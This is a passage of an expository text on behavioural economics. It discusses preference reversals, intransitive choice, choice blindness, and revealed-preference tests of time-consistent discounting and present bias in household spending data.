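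Another possibility is that the way of asking affects the answer. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that someone setting a price starts from the amount she could win and adjusts it down too little. The likely bet's $4 prize needs hardly any adjustment, while the long shot's $16 needs a lot. Choosing between two bets has no such starting point. In their second experiment, which used 49 pairs, a relatively larger prize on the long shot led more people to price it higher but had no effect on how many chose it. The size of the possible losses affected choices but not prices. One student defended his price for a long shot by saying it was less than half the prize. When the experimenter pointed out that his chance of winning was much less than a half, he admitted he hadn't been thinking of the odds.

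The third explanation is that the payment scheme causes the reversals. To encourage honest selling prices, experimenters usually draw an offer at random. The subject sells if the offer is at least her price and plays the bet otherwise. If all offers from $0 to $10 are equally likely, a price of $6 gives her a 60 per cent chance of playing the bet and a 40 per cent chance of receiving between $6 and $10. She is therefore choosing a larger gamble that contains the bet. Stating the true value is still best for someone who maximizes expected utility, since a higher price could only make her keep the bet when she would rather have the offer.

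That argument depends on the independence axiom, which says that mixing two prospects with the same third prospect doesn't change which of them is better. Edi Karni and Zvi Safra showed in 1987 that people who violate this axiom may state prices that don't match their choices, even if their preferences are transitive. Charles Holt had made a similar point in 1986 about paying subjects for one randomly selected answer, which turns the whole session into a single large gamble.

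The 1971 results make it unlikely that this explanation accounts for every reversal. Reversals were most common in the first experiment, where no answer affected anybody's pay. In the third, the students played all their bets, so there was none of the random selection Holt described, though Karni and Safra's point about selling prices still applied.

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, separated the explanations by adding a sum of money fixed in advance. Suppose the sum is $5, between the student's prices of $3.80 for the likely bet and $6 for the long shot. If those prices are right, she should take the long shot over $5 and $5 over the likely bet. Her choices between each bet and the $5 show whether the reversal comes from her prices or her preferences.

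| Her choices against $5 | Explanation of the reversal | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot over $5, and $5 over the likely bet | Intransitive preferences | 10.0% |
| $5 over both bets | Price of the long shot too high | 65.5% |
| Both bets over $5 | Price of the likely bet too low | 6.1% |
| Likely bet over $5, and $5 over the long shot | Both prices wrong | 18.4% |

To test whether the payment scheme caused the reversals, the experimenters used prices only to rank the bets. If they drew a pair of prices for payment, the subject played whichever bet she had priced higher. Choosing a bet therefore had the same consequence as pricing it higher. Even a subject who valued combined gambles in an unusual way had no reason to answer the two questions differently, but the reversals remained.

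So in about nine cases out of ten, the circular preferences came from prices that people did not stand by when they could have the money instead. A student who asks $6 for the long shot but prefers $5 to playing it has probably misjudged the price, so we don't need to attribute a second preference to her, time-indexed or not.

Tversky and colleagues found a similar reversal with delayed payments. People chose a smaller, earlier sum over a larger, later one but put a higher price on the later sum. They would therefore seem less patient when judged by their choices than by their prices, even in the same session. Comparing an advance price with a later one, as in the wage method for measuring present bias, at least keeps the form of the question the same.

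The effect of the question can vary. According to Collins and James (2015), earlier work by Cox and Grether made reversals less common. Collins and James explain reversals through a combination of the units in which people answer (money or probabilities) and randomness in choice.

### When choices are random

People also give different answers when the question is exactly the same. Economists often describe this with a random utility model, in which each option's value at a given moment is a fixed utility plus a random amount:

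U(A) = u(A) + ε_A, and U(B) = u(B) + ε_B.

The agent chooses whichever option has the higher value at the time. Suppose that she picks A with probability 0.7 on each occasion and that the random amounts are independent from one occasion to the next. If we ask her twice, the possible results are:

| First choice | Second choice | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 |
| A | B | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 |
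| B | A | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| B | B | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |

An agent who picks A over B with probability 0.7 each time will choose differently in 42 per cent of repeated pairs, even though u(A) and u(B) never change. At a probability of 0.9, the figure is still 18 per cent. Over ten occasions, the first agent has only about a 3 per cent chance of making the same choice every time, so she would almost certainly fail a test that assumes a fixed strict ranking. A single reversal is therefore weak evidence that anything about her has changed.

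The model makes predictions that a free ranking for each date does not. If we keep asking her, she should go on choosing A about 70 per cent of the time, and A followed by B should be as common as B followed by A. The results of the betting experiments contradict a similar prediction. In the first experiment, 51 per cent of choices favoured the likely bet. If people had set prices using the same random utilities, about 51 per cent of prices should have favoured it too, but only 12 per cent did. Randomness that works the same way whatever the question cannot explain so large a difference.

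### Tversky's lotteries

In a 1969 experiment, Amos Tversky looked for circular preferences in choices alone, without prices. He used five lotteries in which a better chance of winning came with a smaller prize.

| Lottery | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 |

Tversky thought that people might choose by the prize when the chances of winning differed only slightly, but by the chances when the difference was large. Suppose someone ignores differences of up to 2/24. She prefers a to b and b to d because of the prizes, but d to a because d's chance of winning is 3/24 higher. Her preferences therefore form a cycle at every moment.

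*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery et al., 2024) describes Tversky's experiment with five lotteries, a to e. Tversky gave eighteen students a pretest and kept the eight who mostly chose the larger prize between neighbouring lotteries but the better chance of winning between a and e. Over five weekly sessions, these eight chose from each of the ten possible pairs 20 times, and at the end of each session they played one of their chosen lotteries for money. Because their choices varied, Tversky counted a student as preferring x to y if she chose x more than half the time. By his calculation, five of the eight had significantly intransitive preferences.

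Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object to this use of majorities. They imagine a student who meets his adviser three times a week and lets her choose between two of three places, the alumni centre (A), the business library (B) and the coffee shop (C). She chooses A over B two thirds of the time, B over C two thirds of the time, and C over A two thirds of the time. Her majorities form a circle. But she teaches in a different building on each of the three days and always picks the nearer place:

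- On Monday her ranking is A, B, C.
- On Wednesday it is B, C, A.
- On Friday it is C, A, B.

If an agent ranks three options A, B, C on the first day, B, C, A on the second, and C, A, B on the third, each day's ranking is transitive, but A is ahead of B on two days, B ahead of C on two, and C ahead of A on two. In what Regenwetter and colleagues call a mixture model, the agent always has some transitive ranking, but the ranking varies from one choice to the next.

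In one sense this is just the repair that gives every date its own ranking, which fits any record. It becomes testable once we assume that the rankings come up with the same probabilities whichever pair we ask about. Let P(x, y) be the probability of choosing x over y. Whenever her ranking puts x above y and y above z, it must put x above z, so P(x, z) is at least P(x, y) + P(y, z) − 1. Rearranged, this is the triangle inequality:

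P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1.

The adviser only just satisfies it, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Another adviser chooses A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 90 per cent of the time, and A over C 70 per cent of the time. Her majority choices are transitive, but no mixture of transitive rankings can produce these frequencies, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is greater than 1. For such a mixture to fit, she would have to choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time.

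When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data and many other studies, they found no more violations than chance would produce. A mixture is more plausible because Tversky's experiment lasted five weeks, which gave the students time to change how they felt about risk. In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne had found an error in Tversky's statistics, and after correcting it they could reject transitive majorities for only one of the eight students. *Risky decision making* reports that several later attempts failed to reproduce Tversky's pattern.

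However, Ranyard and colleagues report a 2014 analysis that compared transitive models with one that doesn't restrict the choice probabilities. It found strong evidence against transitive majorities for six of Tversky's students, and against the mixture model for three. Ranyard and colleagues also review later replications, in which the choices of about a quarter of participants were strong evidence against the mixture model. Their own analysis supports models in which people compare lotteries one feature at a time, as Tversky supposed, or weigh the difference in chances against the difference in prizes.

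It seems that some people have circular preferences among lotteries like these, but far fewer than a count of circular choices would suggest. The three students are also a poor guide to how common such preferences are, because Tversky picked them from a group he expected to be intransitive.

### What response times add

Even with only two options, choosing A 70 per cent of the time doesn't prove that an agent's underlying utility for A is higher. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, point out that the random part of utility may be skewed. If A is better by 1 unit at 70 per cent of moments and B is better by 4 units at the rest, the agent usually chooses A even though B is better on average by half a unit.

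Response times can help because people usually decide faster when one option is much better. In this example, she would choose B quickly and A slowly. If her choices of B are not especially quick, we can rule out rare, strong preferences for B. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues turn this into an exact condition. Let p be the probability of choosing A, and let F_A(t) and F_B(t) be the shares of A choices and B choices that she makes within time t. Then A has at least as high an underlying utility as B if

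F_B(t) ≤ [p / (1 − p)] × F_A(t) for every t.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − p shows that, whatever time limit we set, she must choose A within it at least as often as B. Suppose she makes 100 choices, 70 of A and 30 of B. If 14 of the A choices and 12 of the B choices take less than a second, she meets the condition at that limit. If 15 of the B choices take less than a second instead of 12, she fails it, and we can no longer tell from the data which option she prefers.

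The proof assumes that larger differences in utility always produce faster choices, so the choices made within a given time limit are those in which the difference exceeds some size g. The condition then means that, for every g, A is better by more than g at least as often as B is. Summing over all values of g shows that the average difference cannot favour B.

How quickly someone chooses can also reveal their preference between two options they never had to choose between. If they pick z over x slowly and z over y quickly, x is probably closer to z in value than y is, so they should prefer x to y. When choices are random, this inference also requires assuming that the noise is symmetric, and the comparison has to use particular points in the distribution of response times, not just the averages.

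This method depends on response times reflecting differences in utility. If the tea drinker always takes longer to order coffee because it is at the bottom of a long menu, her slowness is weak evidence of how much she likes it. And if her tastes fluctuate, the method recovers an average of her preferences over time, which may not match her preference at any one moment.

### Preferences inferred from an earlier choice

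So far we have assumed that choices come from preferences, but choosing also seems to change what people prefer. *Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) describes experiments in which people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explained their choice while looking at the picture. In some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. Most people didn't notice, and some justified the choice by features that only the rejected face had, such as a pair of earrings. Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness.

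The effect also occurs with tastes and smells, not only faces. Shoppers at a supermarket tasted two jams or smelled two teas and chose one. When they tried their choice again, the experimenters secretly gave them the other one. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit, they missed more than half.

The experimenters showed people the same pairs of faces a second time to see whether the trick affected later choices. People picked the face they had originally chosen 93 per cent of the time when there had been no swap, but only 56 per cent of the time after a swap. After a swap, they also tended to rate the face they had been handed above the one they had chosen, even when they later saw the faces one by one. Many of them therefore reversed their recorded preference within a session while believing that they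 were repeating their earlier choice.

This method avoids a flaw in older experiments on whether choosing something makes people like it more. In those experiments, subjects rated some objects, chose between two with similar ratings, and then rated everything again. The chosen object's rating usually rose relative to the other's, but subjects may already have had a slight preference for it that the first rating missed. In the face experiment, people came to favour the option they had turned down, so an existing preference for it is unlikely to explain the result.

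Choosing can change people's preferences even when they haven't compared real options. In a study by Tali Sharot and colleagues, subjects thought they were choosing between holiday destinations that flashed up too briefly to read, but the screen had shown only meaningless strings. Afterwards they gave a higher rating to the destination they believed they had chosen.

We should be careful about how much to conclude from the face experiment. People looked at the swapped face and argued in its favour, and either could have made them like it more, regardless of which face they believed they had chosen. Some may have remembered the supposed choice and wanted to look consistent. The study of repeated choices between faces was also unpublished when Johansson and colleagues described it.

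They also report an experiment on political opinions from a few weeks before the 2010 Swedish election. Participants stated how they intended to vote and answered 12 questions about policy, and the experimenters secretly altered the answers to favour the other side. Participants noticed only 20 per cent of the alterations. After discussing the altered answers, 10 per cent switched their voting intention to the other coalition, and another 22 per cent went from supporting a coalition to being undecided. These are large effects on a subject people care about, but they concern intentions stated minutes later, and nobody checked how the participants voted.

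The experiments don't show that people have no preferences until they choose. Most participants in the political study did not change sides, and people who saw no card trick picked the same face again 93 per cent of the time. That figure may overstate how settled their tastes were, because they too had seen and defended their first choice. Someone who remembers ordering tea on Monday may order it again on Friday because she thinks of herself as a tea drinker. To find out whether she would choose tea without that memory, we would have to ask her after she had forgotten the first order, or mislead her about what it was.

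## Testing spending records for a stable preference

Economists who let preferences vary over time have to limit that variation before looking at the data, or any list of purchases would fit. Several have done this with household surveys, which record what a family bought each quarter and what it cost, but not what the family had planned to buy.

### Constant discounting

Martin Browning published the strictest of these tests in 1989. It assumes that a person has the same utility function for goods in every period, discounts exponentially, knows her future prices and income, and can borrow and save freely. In Afriat's inequalities, each observation had its own λₜ, the value to the shopper of a little more income at the time. Someone who can move money freely between periods will do so until she gains nothing by moving more, and this ties all the λs together. Only the discount factor δ is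 left to choose. Let pₜ be the prices in period t, counted from 0 and adjusted for interest, and xₜ what she bought. Her record passes if there are numbers uₜ and a single δ, no greater than 1, such that

uₛ ≤ uₜ + δ⁻ᵗ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for all s and t.

For example, suppose a woman eats out twice in January, three times in February and once in March, while the price of a meal falls from £13 to £12 to £10. Her record passes GARP, as any record with only one good does, because more of it is always better. She ate out more in February than in January, so the £1 fall in price must have outweighed her impatience, which requires δ to be at least 12/13, or about 0.92. She ate out less in March, although the price had fallen by another £2, which requires δ to be at most 10/12, or about 0.83. δ can't meet both conditions, so no constant discount rate fits all three months.

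Real households do badly on this test. Adams, Cherchye and colleagues (2012), in the first version of *Consume Now or Later?*, applied it to 1,585 couples in a Spanish spending survey, using 15 kinds of goods over eight quarters. Only two couples passed. Many more passed when the researchers used fewer quarters:

| Quarters used | Couples that pass |
|---|---|
| 2 | 90.5% |
| 3 | 51.8% |
| 4 | 20.2% |
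| 5 | 4.9% |
| 6 | 1.2% |
| 7 | 0.25% |
| 8 | 0.13% |

Over a longer record, a couple has more chances to show that they don't discount constantly, but also more time to meet a surprise, such as losing a bonus. Allowing for couples who couldn't borrow as much as they wanted also raised the pass rate over eight quarters from 0.13 per cent to 24 per cent. Survey error is a less likely explanation for the failures, since the errors in recorded quantities would need a standard deviation of about 8 per cent for three quarters of the couples to pass.

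We could also drop the assumption that people know their future income and prices. But Adams, Cherchye and colleagues (2014), in the revised version of *Consume Now or Later?*, point out that without a theory of what people expected, an observer can always attribute their behaviour to an unexpected shock. Being free to assume any shock in each quarter would let us explain as much behaviour as being free to assume any preference ranking in each quarter.

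A failed test doesn't show how far a household is from constant discounting. Gauthier (2024), in *Exponential Discounting under Partial Efficiency*, measures this with a version of Afriat's efficiency index. The condition becomes

uₛ ≤ uₜ + δ⁻ᵗ pₜ·(xₛ/e − xₜ),

and a household's score is the highest e for which it has a solution. The woman who eats out scores about 0.98. Gauthier computed scores for 494 households from two years of supermarket checkout data, grouped into four-week periods. Each score is the product of two parts, the household's ordinary efficiency index for GARP and a remainder that measures time consistency.

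| Efficiency index | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GARP | 0.96 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Time consistency | 0.84 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Both together | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.96 |

No household fits constant discounting exactly, and most of the shortfall comes from the second part. I hesitate to call that part time inconsistency, because it also includes any failure of foresight and any limit on borrowing. The goods include coffee and sugar, which keep for months, so someone who stocks up on coffee during a sale will look as if she suddenly wanted more of it.

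The estimated discount factors also suggest that something is wrong. They average 0.877 per four-week period, which compounds to about 0.18 over a year, and few people discount the future so heavily. Gauthier's method puts narrow bounds on each household's discount factor, but this only means that other values fit even worse.

### Habits and anticipation

A person can fail the test because what she bought last month changes what she wants this month. In 2010 Ian Crawford published a test that allows for habits. Suppose that a smoker's utility depends on what she consumes now and on how much she smoked in the previous period. A packet of cigarettes then affects her twice, once when she smokes it and again in the next period, when she craves more. If she plans ahead, she buys cigarettes until the price of another packet equals the sum of what these two effects are worth to her:

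price at t = value at t + value at t + 1.

The second value may be negative, in which case the first must be higher than the price. An observer can't see either value, but can look for values that add up to the price and satisfy the constant-discounting inequalities. The bundle in those inequalities now includes last period's cigarettes as well as this period's goods.

This test treats a cigarette after a month of heavy smoking as a different option from a cigarette after a month without smoking. The observer has to say in advance which goods are habit-forming and how long the habit lasts.

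Crawford used the same Spanish survey. According to Adams and colleagues, fewer than 5 per cent of his households passed a test much like Browning's, so habits could explain the spending of the many that failed. But even a good fit would not show that habits were the cause, because Crawford and Matthew Polisson found in 2014 that the habits model has the same testable implications as a model in which people's tastes depend on what they expect to consume later.

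Expectations can also matter because people enjoy looking forward to things. Cosaert and Potoms (2024), in *Intertemporal Consumption with Anticipating, Remembering, and Experiencing Selves*, model a consumer who gets pleasure from a holiday before she takes it, and so has a reason to put it off. The model fits about two thirds of the records when tested on a year of spending from the Spanish survey, for both single people and couples. Among the households that fit, spending rises towards the end of the year most clearly on things like restaurants, cinema and long-distance travel. Adding pleasant memories makes the model fit almost every record, but the test then has little power to reject the model.

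Cosaert and Potoms conclude that time inconsistency is "not strictly needed" to explain the data. However, the consumer in their model would be inconsistent without a further assumption. As a holiday approaches, she has little time left to look forward to it, so she would want to postpone it. To prevent this, they assume that anticipation counts for more in her decisions as the end of the planning period gets closer. A consistent preference can therefore fit most of the records, but only a rather special one.

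### A test for present bias

Blow, Browning and Crawford (2021) tested for beta-delta discounting in sophisticated consumers, who account for their later overspending when deciding how much to save.

Let u′(x) be the utility of a little more consumption when she already has x, which falls as x rises. Over three periods, the test requires

u′(x₁)/u′(x₂) = δ × (p₁/p₂) × [1 − (1 − β)μ₂]

u′(x₂)/u′(x₃) = βδ × (p₂/p₃).

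Here μ₂ is the share of an extra pound that she would spend in period 2 instead of saving for period 3. The expression in square brackets is an average over these two uses. From the point of view of period 1, money she will spend in period 2 counts at the reduced rate β, and money she will save for period 3 counts for more because her period-2 self saves too little.

The woman who ate out two, three and then one time can pass this test. With β = 0.8, δ = 1 and μ₂ = 0.3, the first ratio is 1.02 and the second is 0.96. The first is above 1, as it should be if she consumed less in January than in February, and the second is below 1, as it should be if she consumed more in February than in March. (Their product is also below 1, which fits her eating out more in January than in March.)

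Blow, Browning and Crawford applied their test to the Spanish survey and concluded that beta-delta discounting was "a significantly more successful account of behaviour than the alternatives considered". *Revisiting the Non-Parametric Analysis of Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2025) shows that the test is too easy to pass. It allows the observer to choose any μ₂ between 0 and 1, but the consumer's utility function determines how she would spend an extra pound. The observer can therefore choose a utility function and a value of μ₂ that contradict each other.

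To see how this happens, suppose that the woman had eaten out three times in March. She would then have consumed the same amount in February and March, so a little extra money would have raised her consumption equally in both months. For every extra £12 she spent in February she would have spent £10 in March, which makes μ₂ equal to 12/22, or about 55 per cent. But to explain why she ate out more in February than in January, the equations need μ₂ to be below 46 per cent. The record passes the 2021 test if we choose 30 per cent, for example, but no one with beta-delta preferences could have produced it. (This assumes, as Blow, Browning and Crawford do, that utility is smooth and δ is not above 1.)

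The model can produce her original record, with one meal in March, but only if her absolute risk aversion (roughly, how much she dislikes a small gamble) is at least 1.4 times as high when she has three meals as when she has one. With other prices, the required increase can be as large as we like. Echenique and Tserenjigmid say there is overwhelming evidence that absolute risk aversion does not rise as people consume more.

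They show that the test is still too easy to pass even if μ₂ must match the utility function. Such equations hold wherever a small change makes no difference, so they can hold at the worst choice in the neighbourhood as well as the best. Browning's test avoids this problem because a constant discounter's choices are best whenever the corresponding conditions hold.

The same weakness affects estimates of patience. Any record that passes the 2021 test also passes with δ = 1, so the test can never rule out that someone has present bias but no ordinary impatience. Echenique and Tserenjigmid construct records for which the model allows only one value of β and one of δ, with δ below 1, yet these records still pass the test with δ = 1. They acknowledge that the problem is very difficult and that the 2021 paper makes progress on it. Their criticism implies that passing the test is weaker evidence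 of present bias than it seemed, not that the Spanish households lack present bias.

### The smallest change in tastes

Another approach is to accept that tastes may have changed and find the smallest change that would explain the spending. Abi Adams, Richard Blundell, Browning and Crawford developed this approach and applied it to tobacco, where smoking could fall because prices rose or because people liked cigarettes less.

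For example, the two-bundle buyer bought (2, 4) at prices (1, 2) and later (4, 2) at prices (2, 1), which violates GARP. Suppose that by the second visit each unit of the first good had become worth an extra amount a to her, in money. She would then shop as if its price were 2 − a instead of 2. At these adjusted prices, the bundle she bought on the second visit costs 10 − 4a, and the one she turned down costs 8 − 2a. If a is above 1, the bundle she turned down costs more, so her second purchase no longer reveals a preference for the bundle she bought, and the violation disappears. If only her taste for the first good changed, its value to her must have grown by more than 1 per unit, or half the good's price on the second visit.

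A pass rate would be meaningless here, because large enough changes in tastes for every good can fit any spending record. Instead, we can measure how large the changes must be and compare them with other evidence. Suppose a group of smokers' spending fits only if their taste for tobacco dropped suddenly in the year of a health campaign. A change in tastes is then a reasonable explanation, but we would do better to look for another one if their tastes had to jump up and down every few months.

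### Two people with one budget

So far we have treated each household as one person. Suppose that one member of a couple gives each year half the weight of the year before, and the other gives every year the same weight. If their preferences count equally, their joint weight is 1 for this year, (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75 for next year and (0.25 + 1)/2 = 0.625 for the year after. The weight falls by 25 per cent in the first year but only 17 per cent in the second. The couple appear to have present bias, although each of them discounts at a constant rate.

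Adams and colleagues tested whether this could explain the Spanish data. Their test requires each member's share of the couple's purchases to satisfy the constant-discounting inequalities with that member's own discount factor. The survey doesn't record who ate the food or wore the clothes, so the observer may divide these between the two in any way. For things the couple share, such as heating, the observer divides the price between them instead.

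The 2014 version covers 2,083 couples over four quarters. Of these, 14 per cent passed with a single constant discount factor and 97.2 per cent passed with two, one for each member. In the 2012 version, which covers 1,585 couples over eight quarters, 98.4 per cent passed with two. About three quarters of the couples who passed in the 2014 version needed a gap of no more than 0.02 between the members' quarterly discount factors. Couples with an older head of household needed smaller gaps, perhaps because badly matched couples had already separated.

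Adams and colleagues describe households that fail the test with one discount factor as time inconsistent. But the couple in this model make one plan and keep to it, so by Halevy's definitions they are time consistent and violate stationarity instead.

The shortness of the record can't fully explain why so many couples passed, although it did make the test of constant discounting easy to pass. Over eight quarters, nearly all the couples still passed, while only two did with a single discount factor. The bigger worry is how freely the observer can divide up the spending. To check this, the researchers generated random spending records for each household and counted how many passed. About 41 per cent did in the four-quarter study and 52 per cent in the eight-quarter study. A pass rate of 97 or 98 per cent is well above that, but it is weak evidence about any particular couple, because at least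 78 per cent of the random records passed for a quarter of the households in the 2012 study.

Random spending is also a weak benchmark, because most families buy much the same things from one quarter to the next, whatever their attitude to the future. A more informative benchmark would be the pass rate we'd expect from couples with present bias. If they would usually pass, the test couldn't tell us which explanation was right.

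Adams and colleagues also tried an explanation in which both members have the same discount factor but their relative influence over spending can change from quarter to quarter.

| Changes of influence allowed in a year | Couples that pass | Random records that pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 15% |
| One | 63% | 67% |
| Two | 91% | 93% |
| Three | 98% | 99% |

With three changes allowed, each quarter can have its own balance of influence. This explanation fits nearly all the couples, but it fits random records slightly better. The explanation with two discount factors is much more convincing because it fits about as many couples and far fewer random records.

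Single people provide another check because they have no partner to disagree with. The researchers tested 189 of them for constant discounting and scored the model by subtracting the share of random records that pass from the share of real records that pass. The score was 0.14 for single people and −0.01 for couples, which supports the idea that living with someone makes spending look less consistent. But if the test was about as demanding for single people as for couples, only about three in ten single people passed. Something other than disagreement between partners must be causing most of those failures.

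One could reply, as the 2012 version suggests, that a single person also has a patient self and an impatient self. But then the explanation would no longer depend on who lives in the house, and we would need other evidence that the two selves exist.

### Plans that leave no trace

In all these surveys, a person who abandons a plan looks the same as someone who planned from the start to do what she did. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023) stress in *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* that the data therefore don't show the gap between plan and action that defines inconsistency.

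Selden and Wei give cases in which the gap can never be found from spending alone. Suppose someone has £240 to spend over three years, with no interest and no change in prices. Her utility from spending c in a year is its logarithm, and she has present bias with β = 0.7 and δ = 1. In the first year she spends £100 and plans to spend £70 in each of the other two. When the second year comes, she spends £82 and leaves herself £58. Someone else has unchanging tastes, represented by

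ln c₁ + 0.82 ln c₂ + 0.58 ln c₃.

She also spends £100, £82 and £58, but as she had planned all along. The two would match each other's spending at any other prices and income, so no purchase data could tell them apart. A sophisticated person with present bias would also behave the same way in this example. The single record of £100, £82 and £58 even passes Browning's test, because an ordinary impatient person might well spend a little less each year.

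Logarithmic utility is a special case. Selden and Wei show that with the other utility functions in the same standard family, naive and sophisticated people with present bias spend differently, and no unchanging utility function reproduces their spending. They also show that data on savings can help, because savings record what a person planned to spend. Suppose people put their money in the first year into bonds that pay out in the second or third year. The person with present bias, if she was naive, would buy £70 of each, then sell some of the third-year bonds in the second year. The person with unchanging tastes would buy £82 of the second-year bonds and £58 of the third-year bonds, and hold them.

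Even without such a record, we can learn something by watching the same person choose from several menus. Echenique and Tserenjigmid assume that she has one ranking at her first choice and another at her second, and that both stay the same from one occasion to the next. To illustrate their tests, suppose Alice chooses on Friday whether to spend the weekend on the coast or in the hills, and on Saturday what to do there. She can always read or swim in either place. A bar is open on the coast one weekend and in the hills the next.

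| Bar on the coast | Bar in the hills | What kind of chooser fits |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the hills and reads | Goes to the coast and reads | Sophisticated, not naive |
| Goes to the coast and reads | Goes to the hills and swims | Naive, not sophisticated |

In the first row, Alice avoids the bar. If she were naive, she would choose the place with the plan she liked best. Her choices would then mean that she preferred some plan for the hills to every plan for the coast on the first weekend, and some plan for the coast to every plan for the hills on the second. No single Friday ranking allows both. If she is sophisticated, her choices make sense, because she expects to end up in the bar if it is open and would rather not.

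In the second row, she goes where the bar is but doesn't use it. A naive Alice may have planned to drink and changed her mind on Saturday. A sophisticated Alice would have known that she wouldn't drink. Since she read on the coast when the bar was open, she would also have read there when it was closed. So on the second weekend she preferred swimming in the hills to reading on the coast. By the same reasoning, her first weekend reveals the opposite preference.

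Someone who was never indifferent and whose ranking never changed could not have made either pair of choices. Each pair is therefore evidence of inconsistency, even though nobody saw the person's plans.

By the same reasoning, a naive chooser's record can't in general contain a group of occasions where every outcome she left open with her first choice was one she ruled out on another occasion in the group. For a sophisticated chooser, we first use her second choices to infer what she would have done after other first choices. We can do this when the other first choice would have given her no new options and still let her do what she did before. The preferences that her first choices then reveal must not form a cycle. If all her first choices are different, Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that any choices satisfying one of these conditions could have come from a chooser of that kind. If she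 makes the same first choice more than once, we must also apply the strong axiom to her second choices when testing whether she is naive.

These tests don't assume any particular form of discounting, but they need several menus. A single weekend can't violate either condition. Echenique and Tserenjigmid therefore think their tests are better suited to laboratory experiments than to surveys. The 2021 test treats each household's spending as one long choice from one lifetime budget, so we would have to see the same household start again with different prices to apply the new conditions.

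## Stable ends with changing means

Household surveys record what people buy, but most purchases are means to something else. People change their means when prices or circumstances change, so a person's choices can reverse while her goal stays the same.

Suppose a commuter wants only to reach her office by nine. The bus gets her there on time with probability 0.7 and the train with probability 0.9, so she takes the train. Then a rail strike lowers the train's probability to 0.4, and she takes the bus. If arriving on time has utility 1 and arriving late has utility 0, the expected utility of each route equals its probability of getting her there on time.

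| | Train | Bus | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal service | 0.9 | 0.7 | Train |
| Strike | 0.4 | 0.7 | Bus |

Only her instrumental preference has changed. We can test this explanation if we know the probabilities from something other than her choices, such as the railway's punctuality records. If it is correct, she should switch to the bus whenever the train's chance of arriving on time falls below 0.7, switch back when it rises above 0.7, and ignore everything else, such as seat comfort. But if we can attribute any beliefs to her, we can explain every possible sequence of trips by saying she distrusted the train on the days she took the bus.

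We can limit this freedom without knowing what she believes each morning. Suppose that every evening she gives the train a 0.9 chance for the next day, that the bus's chance is always 0.7, and that her forecasts are right on average. The morning news may raise or lower the train's figure, but over many mornings the new figures must average 0.9. Because none can be above 1, fewer than a third can be below 0.7. (If a third were exactly 0.7 and the rest were 1, the average would be 0.9.) If she plans every evening to take the train but takes the bus on half the mornings, either her forecasts are bad or she wants something besides punctuality. Strack and Taubinsky's theorem rules out a stable goal only when a reversal is certain, because it assumes the observer doesn't know how strong the agent's preferences are, whereas we have assumed that we do.

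### Stigler and Becker on stable tastes

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, propose to explain nearly all changes in behaviour this way. They argue that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people", and compare them to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and look the same to everyone. They think an economist who explains a change in behaviour by a change in taste has given up too early, and should keep looking for a change in prices or incomes. They admit that nobody can prove this thesis directly, and ask readers to judge it by the explanations it produces.

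Stigler and Becker define preferences over what people make with the goods they buy, rather than over the goods themselves. A household combines goods, time and skill to produce what they call commodities, such as health or the enjoyment of music. Its utility function ranks these commodities and never changes. Each commodity has a "shadow price", which is the value of the extra goods and time the household needs to produce a little more of it. The commuter's commodity is punctual arrival, and the strike raised the shadow price of producing it by train.

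Alfred Marshall had remarked that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. On the stable-taste account, he wants musical appreciation, which he produces from listening time and skill. Listening builds the skill, so each hour gives him more appreciation than before, and he consumes more because it has become cheaper. The full price of a unit of appreciation is

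w/m − A,

where w is his hourly wage, m is the extra appreciation he gets from one more hour, and A is the value of the time that his added skill will save him later.

For heroin, the last term changes sign because each dose makes later doses less effective. The commodity is euphoria, and its price, w/m + A, tends to rise with use. As the price rises, a user consumes less euphoria but may need more heroin to produce it. Suppose a £10 dose at first yields one unit of euphoria, but later only half a unit. Leaving A aside, the price of a unit has doubled to £20.

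| Demand for euphoria | Units consumed, before and after | Doses, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Inelastic | 4, then 3 | 4, then 6 |
| Elastic | 4, then 1 | 4, then 2 |

Her heroin use grows only if her demand for euphoria is inelastic, here meaning that she spends more on it when its price rises. Stigler and Becker say that inelastic demand makes heroin addictive, whereas people usually think that addiction makes demand inelastic. Hours of listening to music, by contrast, are more likely to grow with experience if demand is elastic. A tax on an addictive drug would therefore mainly take money from addicts without reducing their use much, while a tax on a beneficial habit would mainly reduce the habit.

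These predictions depend on quantities that nobody can observe, because euphoria isn't itself bought and sold. If we only have a record of someone buying more heroin at a constant price, we could equally well say that her taste for heroin grew.

Stigler and Becker treat custom as a way of saving effort. Suppose a search for the cheapest seller costs a shopper C, the best price she finds is p, and the price she pays rises by a proportion d with each purchase after a search. She does best to search about once every √(2C/(dp)) purchases. If a search costs £5, the price is £10 and d is 1 per cent, she should search once every ten purchases. An observer who saw her return to the same shop while another was cheaper might think she was fond of that shop. The same reasoning explains why older people change their ways less than the young when the world changes, even if both want the same things. Older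 people have more invested in the old ways and fewer years to benefit from learning new ones.

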